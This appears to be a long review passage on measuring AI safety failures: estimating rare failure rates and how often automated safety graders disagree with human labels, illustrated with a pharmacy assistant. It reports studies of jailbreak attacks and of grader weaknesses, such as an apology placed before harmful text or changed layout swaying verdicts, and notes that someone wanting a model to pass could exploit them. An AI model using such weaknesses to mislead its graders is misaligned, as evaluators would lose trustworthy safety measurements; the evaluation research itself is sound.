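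A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much less accurate, the interval grew by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. Safety evaluators have to score a prompt before the new model has answered it, and a score based on an old model's failures may be a poor guide to the new model's. The estimate will still be right on average if the evaluator knows every prompt's chance of selection and none is zero.

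### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have taken weighting further with importance sampling, which means drawing samples from an artificial source that produces many more failures. If an input has probability p in the population of interest and probability q in the artificial source, each failure on that input counts as p/q of a failure. For example, a failure on an input that is 1,000 times as common in the artificial source counts as a thousandth of a failure.

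*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on tiny language models with one, two or four layers. In place of harmful behaviour, it used words or word fragments that the model would output next on only one in 100,000 to one in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to produce most of these outputs even once. To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

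Their two importance-sampling methods found inputs that made the rare output more likely by using the model's gradients, which show how changing each input word would affect the output. Another method, activation extrapolation, didn't need to find such inputs. It recorded the model's internal state on random inputs, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,536 real states yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that lead to the rare output.

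Importance sampling was the most accurate, but activation extrapolation also beat random sampling. Activation extrapolation might be more useful when failures are hard to trigger, since importance sampling can estimate a failure's probability only if it finds some examples. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other outputs. An evaluator working with a real model wouldn't have those probabilities. The inputs were also strings of independently chosen words, far simpler than conversations, and every "failure" was a single word or word fragment.

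Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete responses, keeping the prompt fixed. They created an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations (steering). They then sampled responses from the unsafe version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful response once in 100 attempts and the original would give it once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a response.

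With 1,000 responses per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful responses in 10,000 ordinary attempts, so it provides little evidence about probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models don't have.

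Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test to the riskiest prompts in a much larger deployment. For each prompt they estimate a failure probability, q, and convert it to a score, −log(−log q). Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums and minimums) predicts a straight line at the top end:

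> log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. Suppose the worst of 100 pharmacy questions causes a failure once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. Then −log q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If −log q keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will cause a failure about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The pharmacy could therefore predict a serious problem even if ordinary testing produced no failures.

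Jones and colleagues tested this with generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

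To save computing, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 actual responses per request and looked for a substance-specific keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The largest extrapolations in the study were to about 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test. A forecast for a deployment with billions of prompts would have to assume that the line continues far beyond the range anyone has checked.

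The forecasts also depend on the test and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution. In a related test, Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request would have had versions in both groups. This overlap can easily make predictions look more reliable than they are, so the test provides little evidence about requests on new subjects.

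A newer method, described by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages and requires only the ability to send prompts and read responses. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, writes at least 20,000 tokens, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest responses. They varied those prompts at random, keeping only changes that gave responses at least as long as the shortest in that 10%, then selected the top 10% again. After three such selections, 33.5% of the remaining responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 responses. An ordinary random sample of that size would be expected to contain about one response that long.

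This works because length provides intermediate steps towards the failure. Many policy violations have no such steps. For example, a response either names a dose without the required advice or it doesn't. Eshra and colleagues tested only excessive length and repetition, and their prompts were artificial strings of tokens. When they changed how they generated the prompts, some probabilities changed by up to a factor of 100. They say that their results aren't estimates of how often these behaviours occur in real use.

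### Situations that the sample can't include

All of these methods estimate a failure rate for a stated population of prompts. If a situation has no chance of appearing in that population, a larger sample won't include it. Weighting can't restore it either, because its weight would be one divided by zero. Importance sampling could generate the situation artificially, but would give it a weight of zero because its probability in the stated population is zero. Extrapolation extends the pattern found among prompts that could have appeared, and that pattern may not hold for other prompts.

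In the earlier example of an assistant that accepts photographs of prescriptions, suppose that 2% of future questions will include one. The pharmacy replays 100,000 old questions, all text, and finds no failures. The rule of three puts the failure rate on text questions below 3 in 100,000. The rate on questions with photographs could still be as high as 100%, so the pharmacy can only conclude that the overall rate is below about 2,003 in 100,000. Replaying another million old questions would barely lower that limit, because 2,000 of the 2,003 comes from questions with photographs.

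OpenAI's threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 has the same limit. The sample behind it covered only part of OpenAI's traffic, so a new kind of failure could be common in conversations with attached files, for example, without affecting the result. Williams and colleagues also warn that even weighted sampling would not be enough for rare failures that arise from a model's new abilities, if old conversations do too little to elicit those abilities.

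Wu and Hilton suggest getting around this by defining a population of inputs so broad that every possible input has some chance of appearing. This could help answer whether a model can ever fail catastrophically, but the resulting probability wouldn't predict how often the model will fail in use. That probability would also be extremely small for any particular situation, and their methods have been tested only on much simpler inputs. In practice, the pharmacy has to collect or write some questions with photographs, test them separately, and estimate how many customers will send them.

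## How often do automated graders disagree with human labels?

Published disagreement rates range from 4% of verdicts to more than half. They aren't comparable, because each depends on how many failures the sample contained. The grader with the 4% rate missed two-thirds of the failures.

### Checking a grader against people

An evaluator validates a grader by comparing its verdicts with the human labels in a calibration set. The simplest summary is accuracy, the share of responses on which the two agree. The pharmacy's grader would agree with the pharmacist on 62 + 882 = 944 of 1,000 responses, an accuracy of 94.4%. But a grader that passed everything would score 90%. If only one response in 1,000 were a failure, that grader would score 99.9% and the pharmacy's grader about 98%.

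The same thing happens with real graders. Hu and colleagues had people rate 1,250 responses for four kinds of harm, which gave 5,000 ratings, of which 146 were harmful. They then had two language models grade the responses using a written rubric:

| Grader | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.2% | 32.2% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 | 93.4% | 47.9% | 23.1% |
| Always answering "safe" | 97.1% | 0% | none |

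Both models were less accurate than a grader that never flags a response as harmful. GPT-5 found more of the harmful responses than the other model but was less accurate.

Cohen's kappa is a common alternative that allows for agreement by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The pharmacist calls 10% of responses failures and the grader flags 8%, so by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 83.6% of responses. They agree on 94.4%, so kappa is (94.4 − 83.6) / (100 − 83.6), or 0.66. Kappa is more informative than accuracy, but it still combines misses and false alarms in one number. An evaluator who wants to know which way the grader errs needs its sensitivity and false positive rate.

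Sensitivity usually takes more labelling to measure. Labelling the flagged responses is an efficient way to find failures, but it only shows the grader's precision, because the failures the grader missed are scattered among the responses it passed. If the pharmacist read 200 of the 920 passed responses, she would find about eight failures, too few to estimate precisely how many the grader misses.

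### How far do people agree with each other?

A human label reflects how one person applied one definition, and the definitions vary. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for intent to comply with a harmful request. Reviewers hired by OpenAI judged for themselves whether a response could enable harm. Hu and colleagues' annotators followed detailed internal guidelines. A grader could therefore agree well with one group's labels and badly with another's.

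People given the same instructions also disagree. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations and recorded whether each contained a defect. They agreed on 72 (90%), with a kappa of 0.61. One annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified.

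Measured against the longer list, the annotator who wrote the shorter one has a sensitivity of 53% (8 out of 15), while the other annotator's sensitivity against the shorter list is 89% (8 out of 9). In seven of the eight disagreements, one person caught a real defect that the other missed. Some of a grader's apparent false alarms may therefore be real failures that the human labeller overlooked. The grader's measured sensitivity can also be too high, because failures that both it and the labeller miss don't count against it.

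Having two people label every response and settle their differences reduces this problem but doubles the labelling work. Hu and colleagues used two annotators for only 571 of the 1,250 responses, and two more reviewers helped resolve the disagreements. One of the original annotators then labelled the rest using what they had learned.

### Near-chance accuracy under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) reports the most worrying results. It tested 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. It made each request plainly and also used four automated attack methods. Some of these alter the request over many attempts, and one uses a grader's scores to decide what to try next.

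People labelled 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired people through Labelbox, who first took a 10-example quiz, to label the other 4,272. When the researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. They seem to have reviewed finished labels, which may give higher agreement than labelling from scratch.

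They compared the labels with verdicts from four graders built for safety work: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. To measure accuracy, they used a subset of 2,746 responses, split evenly between harmful and harmless for every combination of model and attack. Guessing or flagging every response as harmful would score 50% on this subset.

The four graders did little better than chance. Their average accuracy was 57% in the paper's text but 53% in one of its captions. On a balanced set, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so these figures correspond to Youden's J values of 0.14 and 0.06.

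Making the graders stricter or more lenient wouldn't have solved the problem. JailJudge gives each response a score, and the evaluator chooses the score at which a response counts as harmful. For Llama's responses, no threshold could separate harmful from harmless well, because a randomly chosen harmful response outscored a randomly chosen harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scoring would give about 50%.

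A vote among the four graders would not have helped much either, because their mistakes tended to coincide. For several of the 100 requests, they were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong. When only one of three graders was right about a response, the fourth was right 34–45% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the fourth would have been right slightly over 50% of the time, as it usually was.

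Grader errors can change which attack looks most effective. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate under the automated grader's labels, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false positives.

### What a sample of flagged responses leaves out

These accuracies cover only responses that a fifth grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The researchers filtered the responses before labelling because Best-of-N can produce thousands of plain refusals per request, and paying people to read them would have used up the budget. Leaving out these easy cases makes every other grader look less accurate than it would on all responses.

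Suppose 1,000 responses consist of 800 plain refusals and 200 hard cases, and half of the hard cases are failures. A grader that passes all the refusals and decides each hard case by coin toss will be correct on about 900 responses, giving it an accuracy of 90% and a Youden's J of 0.44. If people label only the hard cases, the same grader has an accuracy of 50% and a J of 0.

Filtering responses with StrongREJECT also lowers the scores of graders that resemble it. StrongREJECT flagged every response in the balanced set, so it would score exactly 50% there however good it is, as would any grader that always agreed with it. A grader that made different mistakes could score higher without being more accurate in general. The sample also contains none of the failures that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't show how many failures the four graders would miss across all responses.

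The sample is well suited to the narrower question of whether a second grader could help separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false alarms, and the study shows that it would have helped little. This matters because an attack's reported success rate depends entirely on the responses that the grader flags.

Of the 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT flagged, the paper reports that 1,437 were harmful (78%) and 5,205 were harmless (22%). The percentages are probably swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also says that the number of responses decreases from level 1 to level 5, so the three harmful levels can't contain more than 60% of the total. StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was therefore about 22%, meaning that nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms by the labellers' definition. Its precision elsewhere could be different, since the researchers chose the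 mix of models and attacks.

They multiply each attack's success rate by the grader's precision, which corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures. For the pharmacy, the grader flagged 8% of responses as failures and was right about 77.5% of those, which gives a corrected rate of 6.2%. But it missed failures in another 3.8% of responses, so the true rate is 10%, and the corrected figure is further from it than the original 8%. A full correction also needs the grader's sensitivity.

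Multiplying by precision can also overcorrect when one harmful response is enough for an attack to succeed. If each flag has a 22% chance of being correct, ten independent flags on the same request give a 92% chance that at least one is. The real figure would be lower because flags on the same request probably aren't independent. The researchers make the same point and recommend collecting several flagged responses per request.

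### When graders and people mostly agree

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, found much better agreement, also on an adversarial test. They wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local kinds of fraud. They gave each one to three commercial models in English and Hausa with four time framings, which produced 1,440 responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every response with a strict rubric. Two safety experts then labelled a random sample of 270.

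The grader matched the human labels on 234 of the 270 responses (86.7%), and 94.4% of its flags were correct. Said and Sani also report a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. Out of 270, these are 10 and 26 responses, which add up to the 36 disagreements, so both rates are shares of the whole sample. The false positive rate should instead be a share of the acceptable responses, and the false negative rate a share of the real failures.

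The reported precision makes it possible to work out the proper rates. If the 10 false alarms were 5.6% of the flags, there were about 179 flags in all:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 169 | 26 | 195 |
| Acceptable responses | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| All responses | 179 | 91 | 270 |

The grader missed 26 of 195 failures and wrongly flagged 10 of 75 acceptable responses, so both error rates are about 13%. Rounding could put the counts off by one or two, which would barely change the result. Sampling error matters more because there were only 75 acceptable responses, and the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 7% to 23%.

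The table implies a kappa of about 0.69 between the grader and the human labels, and Said and Sani report 0.692 between their two experts. By this measure, the grader agreed with the human labels about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

The high precision wouldn't carry over to ordinary traffic because failures made up 72% of the sample. If only 1% of responses were failures, a grader with the same error rates would have a precision of 6%.

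Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, tested whether people would reach the same conclusion as their automated graders at OpenAI. The graders had shown that a new training method, in which a model gives as much help as it safely can instead of simply refusing, generally maintained or improved safety. The researchers sampled 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour and had three to five people compare responses from two models. The reviewers rated each response from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and a rating of 2 or 3 counted as safe.

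People judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% for the older o3. Of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained with the new method scored 90% and the one trained with the old method scored 87%. The automated graders had also rated GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3. They had rated the other two models about equally safe, except on ambiguous requests, where the model trained with the new method did better.

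This supports the ranking of the models, but it provides little information about the graders' error rates. If people and a grader each mark 10% of responses as unsafe, their averages match, but they could have marked the same responses or completely different ones. In the second case, they would disagree about 20% of all responses.

The reviewers also never saw the OpenAI policy that the safety grader applied. Yuan and colleagues withheld it because they wanted an independent view that reflected how the public sees safety. A disagreement could therefore mean either that the grader had misapplied the policy or that the reviewer had a different standard.

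### Seven graders, one set of responses

The choice of grader can change a reported failure rate by a factor of nine. Yang and colleagues ran seven safety graders on 35,508 responses to their disguised Chinese queries. Leaving out the responses whose labels remained in dispute, 20% were unsafe. In this table, J and the last column are worked out from the published figures:

| Grader | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J | Failure rate it would report |
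|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 82.7% | 63.5% | 12.4% | 0.51 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 80.1% | 60.2% | 14.9% | 0.45 | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard (lenient) | 83.6% | 45.4% | 6.8% | 0.39 | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 83.1% | 46.8% | 7.7% | 0.39 | 16% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.1% | 43.1% | 8.1% | 0.35 | 15% |
| NeMo Guard | 80.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 0.20 | 10% |
| WildGuard | 82.1% | 23.1% | 3.1% | 0.20 | 7% |
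| PolyGuard | 33.6% | 43.5% | 68.9% | −0.25 | 64% |

Qwen3Guard appears twice because it can also label a response as disputed. The strict version counts disputed responses as unsafe, and the lenient version counts them as safe. This choice alone changes the reported rate from 15% to 24%.

A grader that always answered "safe" would be 79.9% accurate, and none of the graders beats that by as much as four points. Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard have the same accuracy, but one finds almost twice as many failures as the other. PolyGuard flags acceptable responses more often than unsafe ones, so reversing all its verdicts would give better results. YuFeng-XGuard's reported failure rate is close to the true one, but only because its errors nearly cancel out, with slightly more false alarms than missed failures.

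The labels used in this comparison are only partly human. Three language models labelled each response, and a fourth reviewed the ones on which they disagreed. Three experts then checked 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of those with a two-to-one split and 80% of those with three different answers, and their decisions were final. No human checked the other 80% of the unanimous cases, so if all three models made the same mistake, a grader that labelled the response correctly would usually be marked wrong.

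Some disagreements also concern policy. Yang and colleagues' labels follow a company's internal safety rules, which count faithfully translating harmful content as a failure, while the graders ran with their own standard instructions. In one case, a model translated a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. The label is "unsafe", but YuFeng-XGuard's verdict was "safe", and many people would agree with YuFeng-XGuard.

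### A grader whose warnings went nowhere

In a working product, a failure can also go unreported because nothing acts on the grader's verdict. Zhang and colleagues studied a coffee-ordering agent with an automated quality gate meant to block the release of faulty versions. They ran simulated conversations of five to nine customer messages each, and a person read the transcripts. In one batch, the reviewer found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewer found 23 defects and the gate had caught none, which puts its true catch rate below about 14%.

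These figures measure the sensitivity of the whole gate, not of the product's LLM grader. The grader scores each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and can add a note about a suspected bug. The gate doesn't use these scores or notes. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a hard-coded rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the gate failed none, although the grader wrote bug notes on 125.

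Zhang and colleagues conclude that the grader often detects problems and that the system discards its notes. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the notes with human labels, so the grader's own error rates remain unknown. It may raise many false alarms, since it wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while the two annotators found defects in 11% and 19% of the 80 they reviewed.

The grader's rubric made the notes harder to use. It had no category for about half of the 30 recurring problems that the reviews identified, including problems with keeping track of what is in the customer's basket. The grader filed 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmations or baskets under brand voice. It also used that category for cases like one in which a customer realises partway through an order that they are allergic to dairy but tells the agent to confirm the order anyway.

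The gate might catch a larger share of problems in real use than it did in the study, because the study deliberately simulated many of the situations that the gate handles worst. But the study might also overstate the share caught, because a single analyst found the 23 defects, and the 80-conversation check suggests that one person would have missed some.

### Why do the results differ so much?

The share of failures in a sample strongly affects accuracy and precision, but it doesn't directly affect J. Converting the results to J therefore removes that source of variation, and a wide spread remains:

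| Study | Grader | Responses with labels | Failures among them | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said and Sani | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random sample | 72% | 0.73 |
| Yang and colleagues | Best of seven | All, mostly labelled by models | 20% | 0.51 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5 | All, rated for each kind of harm | 3% | 0.43 |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Average of four | Only those another grader flagged | 50%, by design | 0.06–0.14 |

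Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows probably comes from which responses each study used. Said and Sani's random sample included the easy cases, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out every response that StrongREJECT had passed.

Disagreement probably also depends on whether the grader and the human annotators applied the same rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rubric written for Said and Sani's study. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 only Microsoft's public definitions, while the annotators had longer internal guidelines. The graders in the other two studies had their own built-in criteria for what counts as harmful.

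Borderline responses are also harder to grade, and some samples contain more of them than others. Of the 141 responses that Hu and colleagues' annotators called harmful, 95 were at the lowest severity level, where a small difference in judgement changes the verdict.

The graders also differ in quality. Yang and colleagues' seven graders had J values from −0.25 to 0.51 on the same responses with the same labels, a range as wide as the gap between the studies. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so they don't show how much each contributes.

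A grader's accuracy can also change with the model it grades. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% accurate on the larger Gemma model's responses, under the same labelling rules.

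## What changes a grader's verdict besides the harm in the response?

A grader's verdict can change because a response starts with an apology, or because the grader's instructions include the verdict's consequences. It can also change when the grader is run twice on the same text. To measure these effects, researchers change something that shouldn't matter, keep the harmful content the same, and count how often the verdict changes.

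This design needs no human labels because it compares the grader with itself. If a grader flags an answer but passes the same answer with extra blank lines, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Some verdicts would change even if the grader reread an identical answer, so the test needs a baseline of repeated runs. The edit also must not change how harmful the answer is, which is hard to guarantee when another model does the rewriting.

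### Apologies, length and layout

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 graders that compare two responses and either pick the safer one or call a tie. In the first test, each pair consisted of a response and a nearly identical copy, so the right answer was always a tie. In the second, the pairs came from two different models, and the researchers altered all of one model's responses to see how its share of wins changed. The table gives the range across the 11 graders, with positive numbers favouring the altered response (or, in the last row, whichever response came first):

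| Change | Net preference between copies (points) | Change in a model's share of wins (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and refusal added at the start | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Fake source added | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Offer of further help added at the end | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Same content in more words | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Order swapped | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

The apology had the largest effect when the two responses were otherwise nearly identical. Nine of the 11 graders favoured the apologetic copy by at least 39 points, although the harmful text still followed the apology. The effect was smaller, at 15 points, when the responses came from different models, but that could still reverse the ranking of two models that are about equally safe. An apology before harmful text also misleads keyword lists.

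The order of responses matters only to graders that compare them, so it doesn't affect the pass-or-fail grading in most safety evaluations. Length mattered little, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same with 21 mostly newer graders that compared responses for general quality. The correlation between verdicts and differences in length never exceeded about 0.01, though the study used only one rubric. It didn't test apologies, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's graders date from 2024 or earlier, so apologies may mislead current graders less easily.

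The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND, automates tests like these. A language model rewrites each response in several ways, and the grader marks each version (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). Some rewrites change only the layout, wording or length. Others make the opposite verdict correct, which exposes a grader that is consistent only because it always gives the same answer.

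Dev and colleagues tried four graders on 10 to 16 responses from each of four benchmarks. These are the average shares of verdicts that matched the expected label on HarmBench and on FORTRESS, a test of misuse that threatens national security:

| Version of the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, graded repeatedly | 68% | 83% |
| Layout changed in one of three ways | 50–62% | 73–83% |
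| Paraphrased | 72% | 58% |
| Lengthened | 77% | 65% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 63% | 50% |

The 50% score for one layout change on HarmBench is less alarming given that the unchanged responses scored only 68%. If Dev and colleagues scored both tests in the same way, changing the layout lowered scores by 6 to 18 points. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered scores more than changing the layout did. With so few responses, one verdict can move a grader's score by as much as 10 points, so the harness is more useful than these first results.

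The harness can also edit the record of an agent's work to add or remove a violation. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 added violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 records that should have passed. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records with added violations, so automated editing wasn't reliable on its own.

Someone who wants a model to pass can also exploit such weaknesses, so error rates measured on ordinary responses may not apply when anyone has a reason to mislead the grader.

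### What the grader has been told

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept the responses the same and changed the grader's instructions. Three graders marked 1,520 responses under four sets of instructions, making 18,240 judgments. One set was neutral. The other three each stated a consequence for the model: retraining if scores were low, permanent removal if scores were low, or release to millions of people if scores were high.

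A version of DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop on the safety benchmarks. It flagged 33.1% of borderline responses to HarmBench prompts under the neutral instructions and 23.3% when told about the release. Gupta and colleagues had expected the message about the release to make graders stricter.

The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that the graders became more lenient by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average, but averages calculated from the detailed results in their appendix range from 0.3 to 2.6. The effect also depended on the benchmark. On HarmBench, graders became more lenient in 30 of the 36 comparisons and stricter in 3. On WildGuard, another set of adversarial prompts, they became more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13. This is some evidence that stakes can affect a grader, but not that they generally do.

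Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it was considering the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. That result is hard to believe because the search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should sometimes appear in reasoning about harmful requests whatever the instructions. The search may not have worked properly. Either way, an evaluator can avoid the problem by not telling the grader what will happen to the model.

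A grader should change its verdicts when the rubric changes the definition of a failure. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 graders two unusual safety policies. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed even neutral information about harmful subjects as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%.

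Removing the policy barely affected accuracy under the ordinary definition. The graders seem to have relied on an idea of safety learned in training. Most of them could follow a made-up policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they could apply an unfamiliar rule. Alloula and colleagues mainly tested the graders on users' prompts, but report similar results for responses.

A grader that relies on its own idea of safety would, for example, pass a response that gives a correct, harmless dose but omits the advice the pharmacy's policy requires, even if the rubric states that rule clearly.

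### The question and the kind of harm

Graders agree more about some kinds of harm than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six graders answer several yes-or-no questions about each response. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses, to 300 prompts about regulated fields such as finance and 56 about violence, crime and similar harms. The table covers the English responses. It gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that works like kappa but can cover more than two graders, with raw agreement in brackets.

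| Question | Regulated fields | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |

On regulated fields, the graders' agreement about safety was no better than chance. Much of the disagreement probably came from one grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. This is a difference of policy more than a mistake, because each grader has to choose its own policy when the rubric is only "Is this safe?"

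Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses into five languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed one English response that had no warning but flagged its Hindi translation for lacking one. In the sample they read, this grader was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. This is a concern for the pharmacy because every failure under its policy is an omission.

Some verdicts also changed in a further test that used paraphrases. But some of the paraphrases endorsed a person or decision more strongly or more cautiously than the original. This could make financial advice more or less safe, so some of the changed verdicts may have been right.

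### Do graders favour their own model family?

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour responses from its own model or model family. Dev and colleagues list it as a known concern, and Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. There is less evidence about self-preference in safety grading. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant say it could have affected their results, but they didn't measure it. In the Petri comparison described earlier, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models better scores than other graders did.

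A grader may report a low failure rate for its own model family because it is biased or because that family is safer. To help distinguish these explanations, graders from two families can each mark both families' responses. Suppose grader A flags 6% of family A's responses and 10% of family B's, while grader B flags 9% and 8%. Grader A is then 3 points more lenient than grader B on family A and 2 points stricter on family B, so the difference between the graders depends on which family wrote the responses. Human labels could then show whether one or both graders are biased.

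Gupta and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. Qwen2.5-72B wrote their safe responses and also served as a grader. On HarmBench prompts, it flagged 10% of the safe responses, while DeepSeek-V3 flagged 14%. Both graders flagged 38.7% of borderline responses that a Llama model had written. This pattern would fit self-preference, but Qwen also flagged more of the openly harmful responses (96% versus 87%), so it may simply be the better grader.

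### A repeatable grader can still be wrong

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Many evaluators therefore assume that a grader at this setting will give the same verdict every time.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested whether a grader repeats its verdicts, using a safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature, so the grader ran at the provider's default of 1.0, and its verdicts on some borderline items split almost evenly over 20 runs. At temperature zero, its verdicts still changed on one or two of seven borderline items. Because these items were borderline, the result doesn't show how often verdicts change across a whole evaluation. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, no longer let users set the temperature.

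Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated a full set of comparisons at temperature zero. Between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader, but the changes mostly cancelled out over many responses, and no grader's overall results for the models moved by more than 0.6 points. They attribute the changes partly to how servers group incoming requests, which causes tiny numerical differences that can change a close verdict in either direction.

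Suppose 110 of the pharmacy's 1,000 responses are so borderline that the grader is equally likely to pass or fail each one. Two runs would disagree on about 55 of them, but this randomness would give the reported failure rate a standard error of only 0.5 percentage points. Grading every response four times and averaging the results would halve the standard error.

A grader's scores can also vary more between runs when its temperature is higher. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 responses five times each for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical spread of repeated scores from 0.07 to 1.01 points. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at both temperatures, but this was an easy test because the responses came from three widely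 separated levels of sycophancy.

Running a grader repeatedly can't remove a bias that affects every run. Suppose the pharmacy's grader flags any answer that names a dose without using the word "pharmacist". It will pass "Our pharmacists suggest 10 ml", even though that doesn't tell the customer to check, and flag "Take 10 ml, but ask the chemist first", even though that does. If 38 of the 100 failures are like the first answer and 18 acceptable responses are like the second, the grader will give the same verdicts on every run, missing 38% of failures and reporting a failure rate of 8%.

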